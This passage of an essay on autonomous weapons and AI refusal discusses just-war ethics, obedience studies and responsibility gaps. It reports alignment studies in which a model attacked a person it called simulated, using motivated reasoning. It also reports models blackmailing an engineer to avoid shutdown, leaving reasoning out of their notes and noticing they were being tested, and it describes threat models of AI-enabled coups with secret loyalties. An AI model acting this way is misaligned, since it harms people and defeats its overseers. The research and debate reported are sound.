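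In its working notes, Mythos 5 described its target as a simulated person invented by the test's designers. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, software replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or paused to question it.

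After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked under the same conditions in which they answered, when questioned, that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

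So a model can have a category and apply it correctly when asked, yet act as if it lacked that category. Someone who watched only the attacks could not have known that Mythos 5 would give the right answer. Similarly, a military model that complies with every order may still be able to identify what is wrong with some of them.

Mythos 5 differs from the commander who overrides a limit, because he sees the limit at the moment he decides. Across the models that attacked, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people, and this reasoning often came with the assertion that the people or the network were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that let the model finish its task. A closer human match would be a commander who tells himself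 that the families must have left by now, but who would admit, if a colleague asked, that he has no reason to think so.

The investigators also built 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5. When Opus 5 stopped, it was mostly because it reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly stopped because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to. Stopping at an obstacle isn't refusing, so a count of attacks that didn't happen would overstate how often Mythos 5 refused.

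Some of the better-behaved models may also have realised what the test was for. Newer Anthropic models noted much more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in a test of their conduct, and good behaviour prompted by that suspicion is weak evidence of moral concern. The written notes are also uncertain evidence, because models may leave some of their reasoning out of them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that one of Anthropic's newest models is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

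### Teaching reasons as well as rules

If a model can name a harm and cause it anyway, a developer who wants restraint has to connect what the model knows about harm to what it does. Anthropic tries to do this by explaining its reasons. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the character Anthropic wants its models to have. They generally prefer judgement to rules, and hope Claude will understand most situations well enough to work out the rules for itself. In Arkin's governor, by contrast, the explanation attached to each constraint was only for human readers.

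No instruction or argument is supposed to override the seven exceptions, called hard constraints. They cover actions including helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, attacking power grids, and helping a group seize illegitimate military control of a society. None of them forbids an ordinary air strike that would kill too many civilians, so Claude would have to use its own judgement about an order to bomb the house.

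Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Because tyrants have always needed many people to cooperate, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to count itself among those people and refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power, even if Anthropic asks. The legal publication Lawfare concludes that the company has built conscientious objection into the system. According to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may decline all or part of a task and keep its reasons to itself, but it should be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It shouldn't do deliberately poor work and pass it off as its best. It also shouldn't undermine the people who are entitled to oversee and correct it, a priority that Askell and Carlsmith place above ethics for now.

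All of this applies to the models Anthropic offers to the general public. Askell and Carlsmith mention that the company also has models for specialised uses that "don’t fully fit this constitution", but they don't describe them. So neither a military customer nor anyone in the town can assume that the military's version of Claude would object to anything in particular.

Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour can change what it does more than training it on the behaviour alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can get its way by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The model took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to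 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

A smaller set of examples matched the best results of the earlier training with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In each, a user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the examples never show an AI resisting temptation. But when the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the set, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate went back up to 19 per cent.

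Training on advice to other people changed the model's own conduct so much that the model probably already had concepts that apply to both. The training seems to have linked existing categories to action more than it taught new ones. Sonnet 4 had already been through ordinary post-training, so the experiment doesn't show which stage those categories came from. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to recite the constitution without taking it in, much as some psychopaths can recite moral rules.

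The same researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of an AI, much of which comes from science fiction. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs made the model behave better, even though none of the stories were written to resemble the tests. In situations its developers hadn't thought of, a military model without refusal training might therefore still draw on what people have written about military AIs, which are seldom portrayed favorably.

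Corrective training isn't dependable either. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. But Askell and Carlsmith say that teaching even quite narrow behaviours often has broad effects, and Betley's insecure-code training is an extreme example. Both can be true, because training may generalize much further than developers want or hardly at all, and developers can't yet predict which. They can't count on instilling restraint with a few thousand good examples, or on leaving out one kind of restraint without affecting the others.

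### Filtering the concepts out

A developer who wanted to build a language model without moral categories would have to remove them earlier, from the pretraining text. Developers already filter training data for other purposes. In October 2026 UK AISI published an assessment of filtering as a safeguard for openly downloadable protein models, which learn from biological data. UK AISI found filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable, because further training could undo it. Anthropic has studied a related method that confines knowledge with both good and dangerous uses to separate parts of a language model, so that operators can switch those parts on or off.

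Moral concepts would be much harder to remove from training data than a branch of biology. Deleting philosophy books and sermons would achieve little, because words like "murder", "promise", "sorry" and "fair" also appear in football reports and divorce papers. Military texts use moral concepts too. A manual on the law of war can't explain proportionality without the word "excessive", and an intelligence report may need to explain why a massacre turned a village against the army. A model trained without these concepts would be bad at predicting what people will do, which is a large part of what commanders want to know. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to build one.

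A small model trained only on maps, radio codes and maintenance records might come close to having no moral concepts. It would be more like the target classifier than like Claude, and it couldn't do most of the work armies have been buying language models to do.

### Representing harm and understanding it

One can accept all these findings and still deny that language models have moral concepts. A thermometer represents temperature without understanding heat, and the hidden states that Zhao and colleagues studied may represent harm in the same way. The researchers built a detector that reads harmfulness from those states. On one set of tests, in which users tried to persuade Qwen2 to comply with harmful requests, the detector was right 75 per cent of the time, against 17.8 per cent for a separate safety program. But engineers took those readings, so the detector's accuracy doesn't show that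 the model itself understands harm.

The comparison with a thermometer isn't quite fair, because a thermometer's reading doesn't affect anything else it does. When the researchers altered the harmfulness direction, the model's answers about harm changed, so the model was using that information. Language models can also pass part of Semler's test for moral understanding, which the governor failed, because they can explain in their own words why a strike would be wrong and apply the explanation to a new case.

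This won't persuade anyone who agrees with Véliz that a machine without feelings can't have reasons. The experiments can't settle that dispute, because they measure only what a model represents and produces.

But the objection applies equally to models that refuse. If representing harm isn't understanding it, a public chatbot that declines to plan a strike understands no more about the forty people than a military model that agrees to, and the chatbot's refusal is functional, like the rule-bound system's. Leaving out refusal training therefore couldn't remove this understanding, because the training wouldn't have supplied it.

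A military model that learned from ordinary human writing would almost certainly have many moral categories in the thinner sense, meaning that it could apply them and reason with them in words. We still lack the direct test, which would repeat Zhao's experiments on a model that had never learned to refuse, but it would be surprising if a model could follow the plot of a novel without understanding something of what its characters owe one another. A developer can, however, leave out most or all of the habit of acting on these categories. The nearest human comparison is the amoralist. If the staff officer asked such a model about the house, it could probably list the sleeping families, the officer's small importance and the empty road in the morning, and still choose the bomb at the next instruction.

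## What is lost when a weapon cannot refuse, and whether built-in refusal restores it

In the morning the supply officer leaves the house, drives off along the empty road, and stops to change a tyre, still wearing his slippers. He is a lawful target there, the engineers' rule about ten deaths doesn't protect him because no civilians are near, and all three machines would fire. Suppose an infantryman has the officer in his sights but lowers his rifle because he doesn't want to kill this man. The infantryman doesn't believe that shooting would be wrong, so this isn't a moral refusal.

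### The freedom not to fire

Leveringhaus thinks this difference explains much of the unease people feel about autonomous weapons. He grants that such a weapon has artificial agency, since it interacts with its surroundings and changes them. Human agency, he says, consists in refusing to carry out an order. People may not be able to predict which enemy soldier the weapon will attack, or when, but once it picks one it will carry out its programming. Its users therefore can't revise the decision to kill after they release the weapon, whereas a rifleman can change his mind until he pulls the trigger.

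A soldier who thinks hard and then fires at a tank is also exercising agency, so it is too strong to say that agency "consists in refusing." The argument requires only that somebody at the point of attack could have decided otherwise.

One of three challenges Leveringhaus raises to his own argument is that enemy combatants have no moral claim not to be killed during the fighting, so it is unclear why it matters that someone might spare them. He answers that rights are not the only moral consideration. Most soldiers who die in war have done nothing in particular and were in the wrong place at the wrong time. Even if killing them is permissible, a decent person may still want to avoid it out of pity or mercy.

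Leveringhaus also concedes that the argument may come too late. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet, bombed coordinates that others had supplied, and never saw the people they hit, so they already had very little chance to show mercy. He replies that a pilot still has to decide whether to push the button, while an autonomous weapon removes that decision. But he accepts that a machine is not much worse than what armies already use when its human supervisor has only a nominal chance to stop an attack. He concludes that many accepted weapons are more troubling than people assume.

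The last challenge is the most damaging because, if sparing an enemy soldier is desirable but not required, other goods can outweigh it. Defenders of autonomous weapons say the weapons would reduce casualties, and a large enough reduction would defeat Leveringhaus's argument. An argument from human dignity would be harder to outweigh, but he doesn't think autonomous weapons threaten dignity in any way that artillery doesn't. He therefore claims only that replacing human agency with artificial agency involves a loss, and that its advocates must show a large humanitarian gain.

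### A perfectly lawful machine

The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the structure of the law of war in *Programmed to Obey*. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law at least as well as soldiers do, but object that the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets without ever obliging them to. In practice, armies use this permission selectively because people throughout the chain of command sometimes choose not to attack. Machines that attacked whenever the law allowed it could use all the force it permits against every legitimate target, which would make war very different even if they never broke the law.

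Their main examples come from a passage on "naked soldiers" in Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but the trousers were part of the reason. He had come to Spain to shoot Fascists, and "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". Walzer notes that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill men who are bathing or smoking or look funny. But he thinks soldiers who hold their fire have understood something basic about the right to life, which is that the enemy is a fellow creature whose life is worth as much as their own.

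Shany and Shereshevsky rest their case on the soldier's choice itself. They don't want to rest it on compassion, because anyone who praises soldiers' compassion must also account for their anger. A soldier might hold fire out of pity, on principle or on "sheer whim", and as long as he might, neither he nor his target has to regard the outcome as fixed. They connect this to human dignity, which they think includes being able to believe that nobody has written one's life story in advance.

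A soldier can honestly think until the last second that he might not pull the trigger, and the argument from choice is meant to protect that openness. But openness alone can't be what matters. If engineers added a random-number generator that spared one lawful target in ten, nobody could regard the outcome as fixed, yet few people would call the result mercy or think it restored anybody's dignity. Orwell's story is moving because of his reason for not firing. The argument from choice therefore seems to need compassion after all, or at least reasons of some kind.

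Machines don't have to use force to the full legal extent either. Arkin's governor, for example, withheld lawful attacks that its mission didn't require. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that machines that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build them, and the restraint would itself be scripted. They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection. Like Leveringhaus, they are asking for a stronger justification, not an absolute ban.

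### Human cruelty and human error

Anyone who counts the infantryman's mercy in favour of human soldiers should also count what soldiers do when they are frightened, vengeful or cruel. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. Real soldiers are tired and biased, and combat makes both problems worse.

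Compassion can't prevent accidents, and Heller cites an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. It doesn't reliably prevent murder either. He cites a monitoring project that listed 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He infers from such numbers that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. This inference is weaker than it looks, because refused orders leave no bodies to count and people commit many massacres without any order. Still, those numbers make it hard to be confident in human restraint.

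He also doubts that mercy towards enemy combatants is always good. In another of Walzer's stories, British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view, and frightened him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to murder prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers often declined to shoot would lose, which would be bad if it was defending its country against an aggressor.

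The officer in slippers will also go back to supplying an army that kills people. How much this counts against sparing him depends on how much his death would achieve. If someone else would be doing his job within a week, sparing him on the road gives up little military advantage, for the same reason that the strike on the house was disproportionate.

Schwarz and Renic, two scholars of the ethics of war, answered Heller in 2025. They deny that critics think humans are good at war, and argue that Heller himself makes an unequal comparison, between real soldiers and imaginary machines. For example, he supports his confidence in machine vision with one company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, and with a promotional video for a product that detects hidden weapons in places like shopping malls. Neither example is much like a battlefield, where the enemy hides and tries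 to deceive the sensors. Schwarz and Renic prefer to judge a system by what it does, and quote a report that officers using one American system could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour.

This is a good reply to Heller's evidence, but a weaker permanent objection, because machine vision keeps improving. It also doesn't answer his point about cruelty, since a machine's errors don't make human massacres any rarer. Their better point is about the people who use the machines. They read history as suggesting that the moral danger is acute when systematic, anonymous processes replace individual judgement. A weapon has no hatred, but it will carry out a hateful commander's order without the delays and arguments he might get from his troops. Human unreliability can protect civilians when the order is the problem, though whether it often does is a historical question.

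### How often people refuse

Stanley Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, tested 40 men from the New Haven area. An experimenter told each man to give a stranger electric shocks for wrong answers, increasing in steps to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an actor, who pounded on the wall at 300 volts and later fell silent. Twenty-six men (65 per cent) continued to 450 volts. The other 14 refused to continue, none of them before 300 volts.

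The proportion of men who continued to the end varied greatly with the circumstances. When two people working for Milgram, posing as fellow volunteers, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 men continued to the end. About a fifth did so when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. People evidently refuse more readily when they see others refuse, or when the authority is out of the room.

The experiment is imperfect evidence about soldiers. The men were civilian volunteers who faced no punishment for leaving. Some doubted that the shocks were real, and a reanalysis of Milgram's records by Gina Perry and colleagues found that those who believed in them were more likely to stop. The experimenter also relied mostly on requests and appeals to the needs of the study. In a partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009, nobody continued after being given the bluntest instruction,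 that they had no other choice and must go on. So the experiments may be better evidence of trust in scientists than of obedience to orders.

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, is a study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów and shoot the women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others slipped away or asked for release once the shooting had started, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of the shooting. The rest shot about 1,500 people that day.

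Browning relied on interrogations that German prosecutors carried out some twenty years later, when the men had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance and hide their enthusiasm. To explain why so many took part, Browning stresses conformity and deference to authority, while Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records, blames a deep hatred of Jews. But the main numbers are not in serious dispute. Most of the men shot, even though they had an explicit offer to be excused. Browning also notes that no defendant in the post-war trials could document a case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. The refusals saved nobody at Józefów, because there were always enough other men to do the killing.

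The most encouraging figure, which is also the least reliable, comes from *Men Against Fire* (1947) by the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall. He wrote that on average only about 15 per cent of the infantrymen in a Second World War battle fired their weapons at the enemy, and no more than a quarter in the best units. He said he had learned this from group interviews with about 400 companies. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks showed no sign of the calculations and that an officer who had accompanied him couldn't remember him asking who had fired, so Marshall may have guessed the figure.

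Even if he guessed right, a man who doesn't fire hasn't necessarily refused. He may have seen nobody to shoot at, or been too frightened to raise his head. Whatever happened in the 1940s, later armies trained their soldiers to fire more readily. Heller writes that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill when the law entitles them to, though his source for Vietnam says only that they shot at the enemy, which is easier than killing someone.

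Results from a laboratory, a massacre and a doubtful battlefield estimate cannot be sensibly averaged. The better evidence suggests that most people obey and a minority refuse, and that those refusals matter most when others can see them. Soldiers' refusal is unreliable, but an army that replaced its soldiers with systems built without limits would go from a small number of refusals to none.

### The legal duty to disobey

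Customary international law requires every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. A soldier who obeys such an order is guilty of a crime if he knew it was unlawful or should have known because it was so obvious. In less obvious cases, following orders is usually a defense, since few soldiers are lawyers and armies punish disobedience.

Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* compares nine countries and shows that they differ over how much further a soldier may go in refusing orders. American soldiers must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and their own moral views carry little weight. A German soldier need not carry out an order that violates human dignity, that is of no use to the service, or that nobody could reasonably expect him to carry out.

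Two cases from the Iraq war illustrate the difference. In 2006 an American officer, First Lieutenant Ehren Watada, refused to deploy because he believed the war was illegal. The military court didn't let him argue this because it considered sending troops abroad a political question, and he eventually left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a software project that might have supported the same war. The court found serious doubts about the war's legality and held that his freedom of conscience entitled him to a different task. It said that German law requires "thinking" obedience, not unconditional obedience.

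Both men objected to a whole war, while the hypothetical soldier objects to one strike. Disproportionate attacks can be war crimes, and she knows all the facts that make this one disproportionate, so she would have a good argument in either country that the order was manifestly unlawful. If she had known only that some civilians were nearby, the order would have been much less obviously illegal, and the German rules would have given her more room to refuse than the American ones.

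A machine can't have a duty in the sense a soldier does, but engineers can build it to behave as if it had one. Like the soldier, it would need the relevant facts. It would have no career to lose and no comrades to disappoint, which Grimal and Pollard see as a reason to give machines the task.

### Robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard, writing in 2021, propose "robot rules of engagement" for a future machine that checks orders from humans or from other machines. Unlike Arkin's governor, which checked a robot's own proposed attacks, it could also supervise human soldiers. It would work in stages:

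1. It checks that the order is authentic.
2. It runs three legal tests, which it keeps repeating: whether the target is a military one, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions.
3. It compares the order with the wider law of war, relevant treaties and the country's own military manuals.
4. It lets the order through, or refuses it.

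Refusal comes in three strengths. In passive refusal, the machine tells the person who gave the order what is wrong with it and lets them give a similar order again. In active refusal, it rejects the order outright but will still consider similar ones. In preventative refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future.

Only one of the four scenarios involves a nuclear launch. Two nuclear powers are at war, and the president of one authorises a strike. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general who oversees at least two other launch sites, and then all communications fail. If only one of them doubts the order, the other will still launch some of the missiles.

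Suppose the submarine carries a machine that checks launch orders. It confirms that the order carries the president's codes, then checks whether the target is a military installation and whether the leadership has accepted the expected civilian deaths. If the target is the civilian population, it refuses. If a conventional attack would achieve much the same result, it holds the launch until more information arrives. A machine that rejected only manifestly unlawful orders might let this launch through, because the International Court of Justice has not ruled that every use of nuclear weapons is illegal. The submarine's machine finally checks the order against the country's nuclear rules of engagement, which the commander would hardly have time to study in the minutes available. If it finds nothing wrong, the launch goes ahead.

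Grimal and Pollard recommend passive refusal here, rather than the strongest kind. They describe it as a word of caution, and they choose it because they expect states to keep strategic decisions in human hands. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that such a machine should abort a launch if any check raises a red flag. Passive refusal also fits the scenario poorly, because it sends the problem back to the person who gave the order, and the president is out of reach. In practice the machine would warn the submarine commander, and any real refusal would still have to come from him.

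Their machine is also supposed to detect orders that spring from revenge or fear, partly by checking whether they fit the rules of engagement. But an order can break those rules because someone misread a map, so a mismatch is poor evidence of motive. A machine that treats emotion as a source of error may also treat mercy as one. In a footnote, they ask, without answering, whether a pilot who ignored a machine's advice to fire, perhaps on a gut feeling, could face a court martial if lives were lost as a result. If an army did prosecute pilots for this, a system designed to stop unlawful killing would also make it riskier for them to spare someone.

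Built-in refusal can therefore replace human refusal on legal grounds, and a weapon might do this better than the policemen at Józefów did. Built-in refusal doesn't restore mercy beyond what the law requires, because the checks test only whether an attack is permitted, not whether anyone would rather not make it.

### Whether a person who is blocked is complying

Holland Michel sees a problem even with the legal part. Complying with the law means intending to follow it and acting on that intention. A commander who tries to order an unlawful attack may appear to have met his obligations if the machine refuses, but the refusal has separated his intention from the action. He is neither following the law nor breaking it, but doing "some third thing" that nobody has named. Holland Michel thinks the problem grows as engineers tie refusal more closely to legal and moral rules, because less of the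 compliance is then left to the user.

The objection is right about this commander. If he orders the strike on the house and the machine holds fire, the families survive, but not because he respected their claim on him. He tried to have them killed and failed, so his conduct does not count as compliance.

It is less convincing about everybody else. A second commander might read the same report, see that the strike would be wrong and never order it, so the block would never operate. She would comply with the law as fully as if the machine had no block, just as a driver who chooses to keep to the speed limit obeys it even if her car can't go any faster. She is like Jones in Harry Frankfurt's story, who decided for his own reasons while Black stood ready to intervene but never had to.

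A commander can also comply with the law by choosing to have the block installed. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and a commander who knows that clerks mistype and tired officers misjudge might insist on a machine that catches such errors. When it later stops one of his orders, it is carrying out his earlier decision. A commander who found the block already installed and resented it can't use this defence.

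A practical version of the worry remains. Officers who work for years with a machine that can refuse orders may come to assume that whatever it lets through is lawful, and stop checking. If a clerk's typing error then gets past the machine, no one else is checking for it. How often this would happen is an empirical question, but people are known to defer to automated output, which is a reason to expect it.

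In passive refusal, one of three kinds Grimal and Pollard describe, the weapon hands the decision back to the commander with a reason, so he can still comply with the law or knowingly break it. Preventative refusal, another of the three, takes the decision away from him. The more a block leaves to his judgement, the less it protects the families if he has already decided to strike. For the strike on the house, preventative refusal seems worth the loss of some of his opportunities to comply, since he has many others and the families have nothing comparable.

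### Soldiers' refusal as a check on power

Refusal can also stop a leader from seizing or keeping power illegally, because he usually needs many people's help. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to take control in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group no longer needs those people's cooperation. They describe three dangers. Leaders could openly build systems loyal to them rather than to the law or the constitution. Someone inside a developer could give systems a secret loyalty that later owners don't notice. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or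 hacking. The plotters wouldn't have to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces didn't intervene.

This argument doesn't depend on soldiers being especially good. At Józefów a few refusals changed nothing, because the killing needed only some of the men. A coup is more fragile because it has to look as if it is succeeding, and a single unit that visibly refuses can persuade others to wait. Milgram's result with the two rebels also suggests that people are more likely to refuse when they see others do so. A thousand copies of one model can't provide this check, since they will probably all obey or all refuse, and none will be watching what the others do.

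Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for coups, train systems to refuse such help, and let outsiders audit the systems for hidden loyalties. Anthropic's constitution takes a similar approach for the company's public models, comparing their refusal to that of a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. But a machine would have to recognise a coup to refuse to help with it, and a plotter is unlikely to call it a coup. He may order the machines to protect parliament from terrorists. A soldier given the same order can look out of the window, phone her brother or notice that the supposed terrorists are members of parliament.

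Soldiers who can refuse orders can also overthrow an elected government, and machines that reliably obeyed the law might make a traditional military coup harder. Built-in refusal carries a similar danger, because a company that decides which government orders its weapons will reject gains some of the government's power. A weapon secretly built to serve a particular person or group could also refuse orders, and to outsiders it would look like one with unusually strict moral limits. Built-in refusal is therefore a safeguard only if people outside the chain of command can inspect it.

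They also need a say in changing it. Arkin's two-person override guards against a rogue operator, but a general planning a coup may command both people who hold the keys. Grimal and Pollard expect each state to program its machines according to its own doctrine, which a leader with enough control over the state could rewrite. He would have to persuade or frighten a great many human soldiers to turn them against parliament, but if he controls the rule that makes the machines refuse, he needs only a technician who can delete it.

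## Who is responsible when limits were overridden and when they were left out

When a technician deletes a rule from a weapon, he does it on a particular day, usually because somebody told him to, and the software may log the change. That gives an investigator a place to start. If the weapon never had the rule, she may have only a specification, written several years earlier by people who have since changed jobs, that lists range, payload and speed and doesn't mention civilians.

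### Who decided, and when

If the soldier refuses to bomb the house, nobody dies, but headquarters is still responsible for giving an unlawful order. If the commander has it bombed, he is to blame, and the fact that headquarters also knew about the families does not reduce his share. When someone overrides a limit, an investigator nearly always has a person and a time to start from.

The rule-bound system bombs the house when the clerk types 4. He may have been careless, or sixteen hours into a shift that someone else should have ended sooner. An operator who had good reason to trust his figure has an excuse. The designer knew that people mistype and could have required two clerks to enter the number separately.

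Whoever ordered the rule deleted from the stripped system is mainly to blame. The technician shares the blame if he knew what the rule was for, but he may honestly have believed that the next update would include a better one.

Responsibility takes longer to trace for the system built without limits. The buyer, an office in the defence ministry, asked for software that finds listed people and attacks them. A company designed what the office asked for. A test team ran it on an empty range, where it worked, and a general approved it. None of these people decided to kill the families. They may not even have decided to leave civilians out of the design. Perhaps somebody raised the subject in a meeting and the others agreed to deal with it in the next version.

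| Agent | Decision that settled the outcome | When | Who answers, besides headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | She refused | That night | Nobody |
| Commander | He ordered the strike | That night | The commander |
| Rule-bound system, wrong count | A clerk typed 4 | That night | The clerk, if careless; the designer, if a second check was easy to add |
| Stripped system | Somebody ordered the deletion | Days or months before | Whoever ordered it; the technician and operator, if they knew |
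| System built without limits | Buyer and designer left civilians out | Years before | Buyer, designer and approving general; the operator, if she knew |

The table leaves out the state and the three systems. In every row, the state is legally responsible for what its forces do, and none of the systems meets the conditions for blame.

No responsibility gap can arise in this version of the case, because headquarters knew who was in the house. To test for one, we have to remove that knowledge. Suppose that on Monday headquarters gives the system built without limits a standing order to attack listed officers wherever their phones turn up. On Thursday night the supply officer's phone turns up in the town, and at 2:30 the system bombs the house. Nobody gave an order that night, and nobody had checked who else was inside.

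### The gap according to Matthias and Sparrow

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, which begins with ordinary machines. If a man burns his house down with a normal candle, we blame him, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Learning machines upset this arrangement. The argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
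2. A manufacturer normally passes control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies how the machine will behave.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so the manufacturer can't predict it and no manual can specify it.
4. For some of what such machines do, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the user has enough control to be fairly responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. The parents bought a toy, and the company wrote a sound learning program. Matthias doesn't think society will give up machines like this, because simpler ones can't do the same work, and concludes that people will have to find some moral and legal way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

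Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar worry to war and draws a stricter conclusion. Imagine an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no mistake about who they are. It has calculated, say, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Whom should we try for the war crime? Sparrow argues as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
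2. The programmers aren't responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer isn't responsible either, once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because his orders no longer determine what it does.
4. The weapon can't be responsible, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and a thing that can't suffer can't be punished.
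5. So it is unethical to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it would "treat our enemy like vermin", and relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Sparrow allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, but objects to weapons for which this would be the typical result.

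Sparrow thinks the closest human parallel to an autonomous weapon is a child soldier. A child makes enough of his own decisions that his commanders don't fully control him, but he understands too little for us to hold him responsible. Sparrow expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but then it might punish him for something he couldn't control.

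The standing order doesn't fit either argument very well. Matthias says that the programmer of a conventional, fixed program controls the machine's behaviour in every detail and can rightly be held responsible for any misbehaviour. Sparrow says that if anyone is responsible when a thing with little or no autonomy plays a part in a death, it is the person who put it there. Sparrow's later article *Robots and Respect* puts weapons on a scale from landmines to human beings, and places the questions about responsibility between the two, towards the human end. A program that matches a phone to a house and releases a bomb is nearer the landmine end.

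A real version would probably include some parts trained on data, such as the part that recognises the officer. If that part picked out a baker in the next street for reasons nobody could have foreseen, Matthias's argument might apply to the baker's death. It wouldn't apply to the families, because the system ignores bystanders every time, and anyone who had read the specification could have predicted that.

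### Knowingly taking a risk

Leveringhaus thinks the idea of a responsibility gap lets the people who deploy autonomous weapons off far too easily. They can't know exactly what the weapon will do at a given moment, but they deploy it knowing it is likely to do something they didn't foresee. This imposes a risk on everyone in the area, which may be reasonable in a remote place but reckless over a town.

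This reply applies even more strongly to a system built without limits than to the weapons Leveringhaus had in mind. Headquarters only needed to know that officers sometimes sleep in houses where other people live, not to foresee strange behaviour.

The reply establishes responsibility for the risk. Sparrow could object that the relatives asked about forty particular deaths, but responsibility for other dangerous acts includes the particular deaths they cause. When a man drives through a crowded market at high speed, we hold him responsible for the woman he kills, even though he didn't know which shopper he would hit.

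Leveringhaus also questions whether killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. On one view, what matters is whether the target has made himself liable to attack, whatever the attacker's state of mind. That might justify killing the supply officer, but it can't justify killing the families, who had done nothing to make themselves liable.

The example of child soldiers may even count against Sparrow. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) consider the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. They think Joseph Kony, the group's leader, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Even when a task is permissible, it is negligent to give it to someone who isn't competent to do it, including someone who is nearly competent.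 This seems right, and it holds more strongly for the standing order, because the system had no competence with bystanders at all.

### Whether the machine acts at all

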